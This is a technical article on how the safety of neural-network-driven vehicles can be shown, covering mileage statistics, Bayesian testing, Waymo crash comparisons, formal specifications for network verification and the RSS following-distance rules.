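n = λ × (2.487/(H − λ))²

The constant 2.487 combines 95% confidence with an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the cars really are that much better. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles to show.

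The human fatality rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles became safer. A fleet could therefore match human drivers at the start of a long test and fall behind them by the end. Tests on fast roads require even more driving because fatal accidents are rarer there. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate of 6.62 billion test kilometres for an interstate with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres.

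### The older argument about aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier, with a stricter limit. At 25 miles per hour, human driving causes about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition in an aircraft. Showing that a system meets this limit requires 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a single machine about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability and examined two possible ways around the problem.

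One way to try to shorten testing is to use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the times between failures as engineers correct faults and uses it to predict the failure rate. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, in the hope that they will not all fail together. But the teams may make the same mistake, and ruling that out would take as long a test as the one this method was meant to avoid.

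Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, also considered models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not strong enough ones. A simple calculation shows how little a failure-free test establishes by itself. If a tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate, treating all values as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another s hours is

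t/(t + s)

After a million failure-free hours, the chance of surviving another million is 50%, and the chance of surviving a billion is 0.1%.

### Counting what engineers knew before the test

By the time a car reaches public roads, its developers have evidence about its safety from simulations, track tests and perhaps some proofs. Bayesian inference can take this evidence into account by starting with a probability for every possible failure rate and updating these probabilities as the road test proceeds. But an engineer can rarely justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and a convenient choice may make the system look safer than it is.

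Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one or two statements that the engineer can defend, and then assumes the worst starting probabilities that fit them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied experts with partial beliefs of this kind. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. In the worst case, it fails exactly that often with a probability of 99% and fails every time with a probability of 1%. The chance of failure on the next use is then

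0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

The expert's small doubt contributes ten times as much to this result as the claimed failure rate.

Researchers at City University in London applied this approach to the RAND problem. According to a post by one of them to the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mailing list, they asked how much driving adds to the confidence a developer already has, instead of considering only the miles.

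For a small example, suppose engineers are 90% sure that their fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate H. The worst case puts 90% on exactly H/10 and the other 10% on a rate just above H. The odds that the fleet is safer than human drivers are therefore 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by e^(0.9Hn), so the engineers need

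n = ln(19/9)/(0.9H) ≈ 76 million miles

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most H/10 | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is no higher than H |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

When prior confidence is low, the Bayesian test is longer than RAND's. RAND's 95% describes the test procedure, while the Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this particular fleet.

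One death in this example would cut the odds to a tenth, and the fleet would need another 235 million miles without a death to restore them. The engineers would also have to state the lowest plausible death rate. Without that limit, the worst starting assumption would put the whole 90% probability on a rate of zero. A single death would rule out that rate and leave no confidence.

The shorter test is sufficient only if the initial 90% confidence is justified. The City University researcher writes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial one.

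### Waymo's record

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service with a public mileage record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Because crash rates are higher in dense districts, Waymo weights the benchmark towards the places where its cars drive most.

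The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The ranges account only for chance variation in Waymo's count, not for uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
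| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

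These differences are much too large to be due to chance. The comparison covers every crash in which something touched a moving Waymo car, whoever was at fault. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The count of three serious crashes may rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of that row until it has the police report.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, using data from 56.7 million miles (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, 2025). They work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made one. Its researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less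 often than people*, 2026). Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers (*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results for all crashes varied more between cities, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few miles. The agreement on injury crashes is good evidence that Waymo's result does not depend on its choice of method.

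The record covers the whole service, including maps, sensors, conventional software and people who advise the cars remotely in unusual situations, so it doesn't show how often any one neural network fails.

### Disputes over the comparison

Part of the difference depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human rate to account for this. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so human drivers may look better than they are in those rows.

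The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests comparing Waymo with new cars that have modern driver assistance. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a similar comparison using insurance claims from 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with cars built from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. There is no similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

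A driverless car also often has nobody inside to be hurt. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This lowers the injury rate without making the driving better. But empty seats cannot explain most of the lower injury rate, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the Waymo car, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%.

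The results support a claim only about the cities and conditions studied. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The five cities get hardly any snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. It also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

Even this limited analysis is impossible for other companies, because NHTSA requires them to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS had to delete hundreds of duplicate reports and judge the rest by hand. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, scraping a car's underside on the way into a car park counted as a crash, so totals of minor crashes before and after the change are not comparable. IIHS concludes that the reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

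### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, a fleet that drove this distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. With one death, the requirement rises to 435 million. The right benchmark for these cities' surface streets may also differ from the national rate.

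If the true difference is large, the test requires far fewer miles than RAND's 11 billion. If Waymo's death rate were 80% below the human rate, about 580 million miles would give an 80% chance of showing that it is lower. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, its total would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

The low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely, but the two need not fall by the same proportion, because a rare fault that usually kills would barely change the injury figures. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results have the usual limits of simulation. The crashes also all come from human driving, so they cannot include failures that only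 a machine would cause.

### After a software update

Waymo's total combines miles driven with many versions of its software. The company argues that splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes to compare, and that researchers have long pooled versions and even manufacturers when studying features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on road safety so far. The pooled data are weaker evidence about the next version, since a retrained network may fail on inputs that its predecessor handled correctly.

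The small Bayesian example can show how much an update costs. After 76 million miles without a death, the engineers were 95% confident in their fleet. Suppose they then install an update and are 90% sure that it has not made the cars more dangerous. In the worst case, their confidence falls to

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

This is lower than the 90% they had before the test began, and they need another 119 million miles to get back to 95%. If they are 99% sure that the update did no harm, they need only 19 million miles, about five weeks of driving for the current Waymo fleet.

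Checks made before a release, such as rerunning proofs and simulations on the new version, therefore determine how much of the earlier driving record still applies. Waymo says its crash statistics do not establish whether a release is safe enough. It decides this by testing each new version against set criteria and by relying on a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It then uses the miles driven to check whether those decisions were right.

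### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had counted about twenty cases since the start of the school year, several of them after Waymo sent out a fix. Waymo reported no injuries.

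This fault does not show up in the injury statistics, because a car rarely meets a stopped school bus and a child is rarely crossing when it does. Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin is 84% below the human benchmark, and none of its crashes there has involved a serious injury. A regulator who looked only at crashes per mile would have had no reason to act until a car hit a child.

The useful figure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which is much easier to measure than a death rate. By the zero-failure formula, 300 independent encounters without a violation show at 95% confidence that the car breaks the rule in less than 1% of encounters. Engineers can stage these encounters on a test track before every release, varying the light, the traffic and the position of the bus. But they first have to think of the rule and write down exactly when a car must stop and when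 it may go on.

### Drones

There seems to be no comparable public record for drones controlled by neural networks. Compiling one would require a common definition of an accident, the hours flown by each type of aircraft and a benchmark from human pilots on similar flights. Collision avoidance is even harder to assess from flight hours, because a drone can fly for a long time without meeting another aircraft on a dangerous course, and those hours don't test the advice its collision-avoidance system would give. The collision figures for ACAS Xu come from simulated encounters, so the evidence for its networks still comes from simulation and proof.

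## What properties could be required of every network of a kind?

It is easy to say in words that a car must slow down as soon as a stop sign appears in front of it, but hard to state this as a property of a camera network, whose inputs are pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that somebody would have to describe every stop sign, at every position, angle and distance, as conditions on brightness values. Nobody has such a description, just as nobody has one for pedestrians.

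General properties compare a network's answers with one another instead of with the right answer. For example, a specification can require that a speck of dust on the lens not change how the network classifies a stop sign, without defining what a stop sign is. However, a network can meet such requirements with consistent answers that are all wrong.

### Templates and their blanks

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) sorts properties by what they refer to. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, refer only to distances between inputs. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs mean. Property 3 for ACAS Xu, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Hyperproperties relate several runs of a network and should hold for any inputs, including ones unlike the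 training data.

Local robustness is a general property, but its parameters, such as the permitted change ε, must be set for each application. For pixels with values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.05 allows a slight change in brightness. The distance to an intruder can be up to 60,760 feet. If an engineer scales that distance to the same range, ε = 0.05 allows it to change by about 3,000 feet, which may well change the right advisory.

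### Robustness at every test image

The most common general requirement applies this template to every input in a test set. For a sign reader, this means that no slight change to any test picture may alter the reading. The guarantee covers only pictures within ε of a test picture. A photograph of the same sign taken an hour later will usually differ from every test picture by more than ε in at least one pixel, so the guarantee won't cover it.

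Checking more pictures hardly increases the share of possible images covered. For grey images of 28 by 28 pixels and ε = 0.1, the permitted variations of one picture make up at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of all possible images. The variations of 60,000 pictures together make up less than 10⁻⁵⁴³.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record. The inputs a network will receive in use form a small subset, called the data manifold, and Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover only this subset. But in most cases nobody can define the subset mathematically. The usual substitute is a set of small regions around the training examples, which has the same gaps.

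### Why global robustness allows only one answer

An engineer might respond by dropping the test set and requiring robustness everywhere:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, decision(x) = decision(x′)

This is the basic form of global robustness. Only a network that gives the same answer to every input can satisfy it.

Let a be a photograph of a stop sign and b a photograph of a speed-limit sign, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Blend one into the other in n equal steps:

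x₀ = a, x₁ = a + (b − a)/n, x₂ = a + 2(b − a)/n, …, xₙ = b

No pixel changes by more than 1/n in a step. If n is at least 1/ε, neighbouring images are within ε of each other, so they must receive the same decision. Therefore

decision(a) = decision(x₁) = decision(x₂) = … = decision(b)

For ε = 0.05, twenty steps are enough. Since a and b could be any two images, the network must give every image the same label.

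The argument works for any connected input space, because small steps can link any two points in it. It fails only where a gap wider than ε separates groups of inputs. A switch for "landing gear up" or "landing gear down" creates such a gap, but within each setting the network would still have to give a single answer. Photographs of stop signs and of speed-limit signs might also form separate groups if the blends between them did not count as inputs, but excluding the blends would require the missing definition of a realistic picture.

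### Limiting how fast the scores change

A requirement on the scores behind the decision avoids this trap. Lipschitz continuity limits how steeply the scores may change:

for all x and x′, ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

Here f(x) is the list of scores and K is the Lipschitz constant. Small changes may add up along the chain of blended images, so the network can still give different answers at the two ends. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) gives the formula and a related property for a fixed distance ε. If two inputs differ by at most ε, no score may differ by more than a set amount.

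A proven K gives a robustness guarantee at every input, including new images. If the input changes by at most ε, the leading score can fall by at most Kε and the runner-up can rise by at most Kε, so the decision stays the same whenever the lead is greater than 2Kε. With K = 2 and ε = 0.05, a lead of more than 0.2 is enough.

K is hard to choose. Many network designs always have some finite Lipschitz constant, as Boetius and Leue note, so the requirement means little until someone sets a value for K, and the right value depends on the task. An emergency brake that goes from no force to full force as the gap to an obstacle shrinks from 30 to 28 metres needs a K of at least 50 percentage points per metre. A lower K might make it brake too early or too late. But the same K must then apply to every input, including those where such a steep response would be a fault.

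### Letting the network abstain

Another repair gives the network an extra output, ⊥, which means that it has no robust answer. This idea comes from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. The requirement becomes

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, decision(x) = decision(x′), or at least one of them is ⊥

The network abstains, returning ⊥, whenever its top score leads the next-highest by less than a margin determined by the Lipschitz constants. Any two inputs given different labels other than ⊥ must therefore be more than ε apart. Along the chain from the stop sign to the speed-limit sign, the decision can now change from one label to another only by passing through ⊥.

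The band can cover a large part of the input space. For example, a classifier might label a 28-by-28 grey image "bright" if its 784 pixel values add up to more than 392, and "dark" otherwise. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the same direction moves the total by 78.4, so the network has to abstain over a range of totals about that wide. For images of random noise, the total has a standard deviation of only about 8. If the range is centred on 392, the network abstains on all but roughly one in a million of these images. Real photographs vary more in overall brightness, so it would abstain on fewer of them.

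A network that always abstains also meets the requirement. Engineers therefore have to limit how often the network may abstain in use, and a suitable limit depends on the application and its distribution of inputs. They must also decide what the vehicle does when the network abstains, because a system that advises a pilot can give no advice for a while, but a car on a motorway still has to be steered.

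### Ignoring answers the network is unsure of

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, keep the original outputs and add a condition on confidence:

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, if confidence(x) > κ, then decision(x) = decision(x′)

The confidence is the largest value that the network's last layer produces after turning the scores z₁, …, zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

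e^(zᵢ)/(e^(z₁) + … + e^(zₙ))

This step is the softmax function. The network may now change its answer between two kinds of input, as long as its confidence is at or below κ when it does.

Athavale's team tested four small networks, each with at most 50 units, that use personal data to predict outcomes such as credit risk, income or reoffending. On the credit network, they found counterexamples for values of κ below 0.7 and proved the property above 0.75, even for large changes to the input. On the other three, they proved it for all confidences above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

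These proofs do not cover inputs for which the network's confidence is κ or lower. A network can also meet the condition in a useless way. Dividing all the scores by a large number leaves every decision unchanged but brings all the confidences close to 1/n. If none of them exceeds κ, the property holds regardless of the network's decisions. An authority would therefore also have to require a minimum share of answers with confidence above κ.

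There is a technical cost too. Softmax contains exponentials, which many verifiers cannot handle, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with an approximation made of 35 straight pieces. For n classes, the confidence may then be wrong by up to

(n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)² + 0.01

The error is 0.01 for two classes, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. To cover a true confidence of κ, the proof must succeed at κ minus this error, and it is valid only where the approximate confidence exceeds 0.5. With ten classes, κ would have to be above 1, so the general theorem gives no usable threshold, and a network that reads German road signs has to distinguish 43 classes.

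### Monotonicity

Engineers often know in which direction an answer should move even if they do not know the answer itself. The estimated remaining life of a bearing should not rise when its vibration gets worse, and a brake should not ease off as an obstacle comes closer. For an output that must not rise with input i, the requirement is

for all x and x′ with x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and all other inputs equal, f(x′) ≤ f(x)

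The competition's properties for aircraft components include a local version, which Ladner and colleagues describe as covering shifts of 5% to 20% from a given set of sensor readings.

A requirement of this kind is easy to write incorrectly. Boetius and Leue's formula omits the condition that all other inputs stay equal. If two inputs agree in xᵢ and differ elsewhere, each counts as the "larger" one, so f(x′) ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ f(x′) must both hold, and the outputs must be equal. Taken literally, the formula forbids the output to depend on anything except input i. A verifier would reject almost every useful network because of this error in the specification.

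Even the correct formula applies only to some inputs. As an intruder moves from a drone's left to its right, the better turn switches sides, so the score for a left turn has no single direction in which it should move. Similarly, a brighter pixel does not make a pedestrian more or less likely. Someone who knows the application has to choose which inputs the formula covers and the direction for each.

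### Fairness and symmetry

Some differences between inputs should not matter at all. Dependency fairness requires that

for all x and x′ that differ only in a sensitive attribute, decision(x) = decision(x′)

The attribute might be a person's sex or ethnicity. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that predicts reoffending against a version of the property that applies only when the network's confidence is above a threshold. They found pairs of nearly identical people of different ethnicity who received different predictions, even when the network's confidence for one of them was above 0.99. They could prove the property only at a threshold of 0.999, and the proof took almost three hours.

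A developer can satisfy dependency fairness by withholding the attribute from the network. Boetius and Leue call the criterion overly simplistic because withholding the attribute does not make decisions fair in practice. The definition also does not apply directly to a pedestrian detector. The detector should find children as reliably as adults, but no single input number stands for "child", and turning an adult into a child in the image changes hundreds of pixels.

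Symmetry is a similar requirement for physical systems. If an encounter between two aircraft is reflected in a mirror, one might expect the advisory to change from left to right and otherwise stay the same:

f(mirror(x)) = mirror(f(x))

Requiring perfect symmetry causes a problem when an intruder flies at the drone head-on and no turn is in progress. This situation is its own mirror image, so a perfectly symmetric network cannot favor left or right. The only advisory that is its own mirror image is "clear of conflict", which Property 3 forbids here. The designers would have to break the symmetry on purpose, for example with a rule that the drone turns right.

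### Comparing several runs of one network

Global robustness, monotonicity and fairness are hyperproperties because a counterexample to any of them consists of at least two inputs and their outputs. Refuting one therefore takes at least two runs of a network, while refuting Property 3 takes only one.

Ordinary verifiers can still check them with a construction known as self-composition. The engineer puts two copies of the network side by side, feeds x to one and x′ to the other, and treats the pair as a single larger network. Boetius and Leue add two small networks that they construct by hand instead of training. The first produces the pairs of inputs to compare. For robustness, it takes an image x and a list of changes t, each between −ε and ε, and outputs x and x + t, cutting off any pixel values outside the permitted range. The second receives the inputs and outputs of both copies and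 calculates one number. If no score may differ by more than η, this number is

η − (largest difference between matching scores)

The hyperproperty holds if the number is never negative, which is the kind of property verifiers can already check. Both small networks need only sums and ReLU units, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and the absolute value of a is max(a, −a).

The larger network is harder to verify. A second copy doubles the number of ReLU units, which squares the number of possible combinations of cases. The inputs also range over the whole input space instead of a small region around one picture. Checking fairness requires one copy for every value of the sensitive attribute.

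A verifier can also lose track of how the two copies' inputs are related. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, and its two copies receive inputs x and x′, which lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Bounding each copy separately shows only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, which would allow them to differ by as much as 1. A method must track how x′ depends on x to find the true limit of 0.1. Boetius and Leue point to specialised methods that track this dependence for global robustness, a property that researchers had found infeasible to verify in 2017. They report no experiments with their own general construction.

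### A second network as the definition

None of these properties defines a stop sign. Xie and colleagues propose to let another network do it. They train a specification network g to recognise stop signs and nothing else, and require of the driving network f that

if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "slow down"

A verifier can treat f and g as one combined network and search for an image on which the rule fails. A specification network can also represent the data manifold. Xie's team use an autoencoder for this, a network trained to reproduce its input. It usually copies familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly, so they require the property only for images it copies with little error.

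Xie and colleagues tested both ideas on very small networks that classified either handwritten digits or ten classes of German traffic signs, with the signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. In one test, the classifier f had to choose a class whenever the specification network g recognised it. The verifier proved this for every traffic-sign network. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time. They believe the traffic-sign proofs succeeded because the images had such low resolution. The property would also hold if g never recognised anything, so a proof of this form needs a separate check that g responds to real signs.

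The autoencoder made counterexamples more useful. Without it, when the verifier checked whether a digit network was always confident in its answers, the counterexamples looked like random noise. With the autoencoder as a filter, the verifier found counterexamples that were recognisable digits, which can help a developer find the fault.

g is also a trained network and may be wrong. If both networks miss a faded stop sign, the car drives on without violating the rule. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, f violates the rule by not braking. The proof establishes only that f's behavior is consistent with g's output, so someone still has to check g against the real world.

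Xie and colleagues give advice on avoiding systematic errors, though they do not answer this objection directly. They recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design and different training settings. Researchers and companies could share specification networks publicly, and regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A specification network that does one job is easier to examine than a network that drives, and many people could examine it if it were public.

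This makes shared mistakes less likely but does not rule them out. As Butler and Finelli argued about separately written programs, ruling out shared failures takes as much testing as the method was supposed to save. A single official network would also create a new risk, because every car trained to agree with it could have the same blind spots.

### From metres to network inputs

Even when engineers can state a requirement exactly, they do so in units such as metres and seconds, while the network works with scaled, unitless numbers. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) use "embedding gap" to mean the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the network's numbers.

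Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per time step in each step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. A network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, both measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change c in the car's sideways speed. The car stays on the road if, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

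−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let p be the true position now and q the position one step ago. If nothing changed, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as in the last, to 2p − q. The controller and the wind alter this:

next position = 2p − q + c + (change in wind)

The rule means that c = −2x + y + r, where r is smaller than 1.25 in size. Writing the readings as x = p + e and y = q + e′, where e and e′ are the sensor errors, gives

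next position = r + (change in wind) − 2e + e′

This is always less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3 metres from the middle, which is half the width of the road. The same argument applies at every step, so the car never leaves the road, whatever network produces c.

The network itself does not receive x and y. It receives u = (x + 4)/8 and v = (y + 4)/8, because networks train better on numbers between 0 and 1. In these terms, the rule becomes

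2.75 < c + 16u − 8v < 5.25, for all u and v between 0.09375 and 0.90625

A road engineer could hardly recognise the safety rule in this line or spot a mistake in it. Without a common language, developers also have to write the rule separately for the training software, the verifier, and the theorem prover that checks the argument about the car, with no guarantee that the three versions agree.

### Writing the rule once

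The developer writes the rule once in the Vehicle language, using metres, and includes the scaling formula. The Vehicle program translates the rule for all three tools. For training, it produces a formula that measures how badly the network breaks the rule, so that training can reduce this number. For verification, it writes queries for Marabou, a verifier based on the simplex method like Reluplex, and converts any counterexample back into metres. Once Marabou proves the property, Vehicle passes the result to the theorem prover Agda, in which Daggitt and colleagues proved that a car obeying the rule stays on the road. Vehicle also stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, so the combined proof stops working if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again.

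Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy, and the method has limits. Training with the rule does not guarantee that the finished network obeys it. Vehicle can verify only what Marabou can, which excludes products of two unknown quantities and statements such as "for every situation there is a safe manoeuvre". Vehicle also treats the network's numbers as exact, and the Agda proofs depend on the verifier's result being correct.

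Discrete inputs cause another problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input coded as 0 or 1. To save time, engineers often have the verifier check all the values in between as well, and it may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which is meaningless because the input never takes that value.

The gap is much wider for cameras. A program can undo the scaling formula in the example, but no formula turns "a pedestrian 20 metres ahead" into the set of all matching images. Daggitt and colleagues say their method does not easily apply to computer vision because it lacks clear criteria for correctness. An image generator or a specification network could fill the gap, but the proof would then depend on how well that network was trained.

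### A common format for queries

Verifiers also need a shared format for stating what to check. The annual competition uses a text format called VNN-LIB. Its first version could describe only one network with one input and one output, and each query covered a single run. Cordeiro and colleagues show a local robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but about two thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The format also had no official grammar, and different tools accepted slightly different versions.

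*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory of the format that replaces the old one. The table shows how the new format handles requirements that the old one could not express directly.

| Requirement | With the old format | With VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare two runs of one network, as in monotonicity or global robustness | Merge two copies into one network file | Declare a second network "equal to" the first |
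| Compare a network with its retrained or compressed version | Merge both into one file | Declare the second "isomorphic to" the first, with the same structure but different weights |
| Make the permitted output depend on the input | Add connections that carry the input to the output | Write the condition directly |
| Restrict the value of a unit inside the network | Use special tools | Declare the unit by name |
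| State whether the proof may ignore rounding | Not possible | Choose a computer number type, or "real" to permit exact arithmetic |

The old workarounds created a safety problem, because engineers who merge or extend a network to verify it are checking a different file from the one that runs in the vehicle. One benchmark in the competition, based on the aircraft taxiing network, needed extra connections just to compare the output with a linear function of the input. Merging also obscures the fact that two parts are identical. With the "equal to" declaration, the verifier can reuse its results from one copy for the other, which makes the search much more efficient.

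Comparing a retrained network with the old one could be particularly useful for vehicles that receive regular software updates. A developer could try to prove that the new network's outputs stay within a set distance of the old one's in the situations that earlier tests covered. Such a proof would not rule out faults that both versions share.

Roy and colleagues also defined the exact mathematical meaning of every query and used Agda to check the definitions for consistency. This gives tool makers a fixed standard for proving their software correct. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in the new format. The tools could read most of the queries and went back to the old version when a query used a feature they did not support. The organisers want to use only VNN-LIB 2.0 from 2027.

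## Can safety rules be set for the vehicle, whatever network drives it?

In Daggitt and colleagues' crosswind example, any network that satisfies one inequality keeps the car on the road. Engineers can also write rules that cover only the vehicle's movements, such as how close it may come to the car ahead. They don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels to write such a rule, and it still applies after a developer retrains the network. A separate program can enforce the rule while the vehicle is driving, so nobody has to prove anything about the network itself.

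### Five rules of careful driving

A widely used set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They work for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and proposed RSS because showing safety by mileage alone takes too much driving. RSS gives a mathematical form to the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. It has five rules:

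1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another road user fails to give it.
4. Take care where something blocks the view.
5. Avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another.

A car that obeys all five rules can still be in a crash. On a busy motorway, for example, it cannot stop another car from swerving into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and that it makes up for other drivers' mistakes where it can.

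### The safe following distance

For the first rule, RSS assumes the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car, ρ its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time and b the minimum braking it will then apply. The front car has speed w and maximum braking B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

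Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. The rear car responds in 1 second, accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8. The gap is

30 + 1 + 32²/8 − 30²/16 = 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25 ≈ 103 metres

The table shows how this result changes with the assumptions. All braking figures are in metres per second squared.

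| Assumption | Safe gap at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|
| As above | 103 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 | 39 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 159 m |
| Steep descent: rear car brakes at 3, front car at 7 | 137 m |
| Ice under the rear car only: it brakes at 2 | 231 m |
| Ice under both cars: both brake at 2 | 62 m |

When the gap becomes too short, RSS requires the rear car to make a "proper response". The car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

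### Neighbouring lanes, junctions and blocked views

Cars in neighbouring lanes need a safe sideways distance between them. RSS assumes that both drift towards each other during the response time and then slow their drift to zero. If each accelerates sideways at 0.2 metres per second squared for one second and then slows at 0.8, it moves 12.5 centimetres, so the cars need 25 centimetres between them plus a small margin.

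Under RSS, a situation is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Otherwise, RSS would forbid driving side by side. The proper response depends on which distance became too short last. A car that was safely behind another and came too close must brake. If two cars were side by side and one starts to cut in, the one cutting in must stop moving sideways. If it carries on, the fifth rule requires the other car to brake or swerve if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

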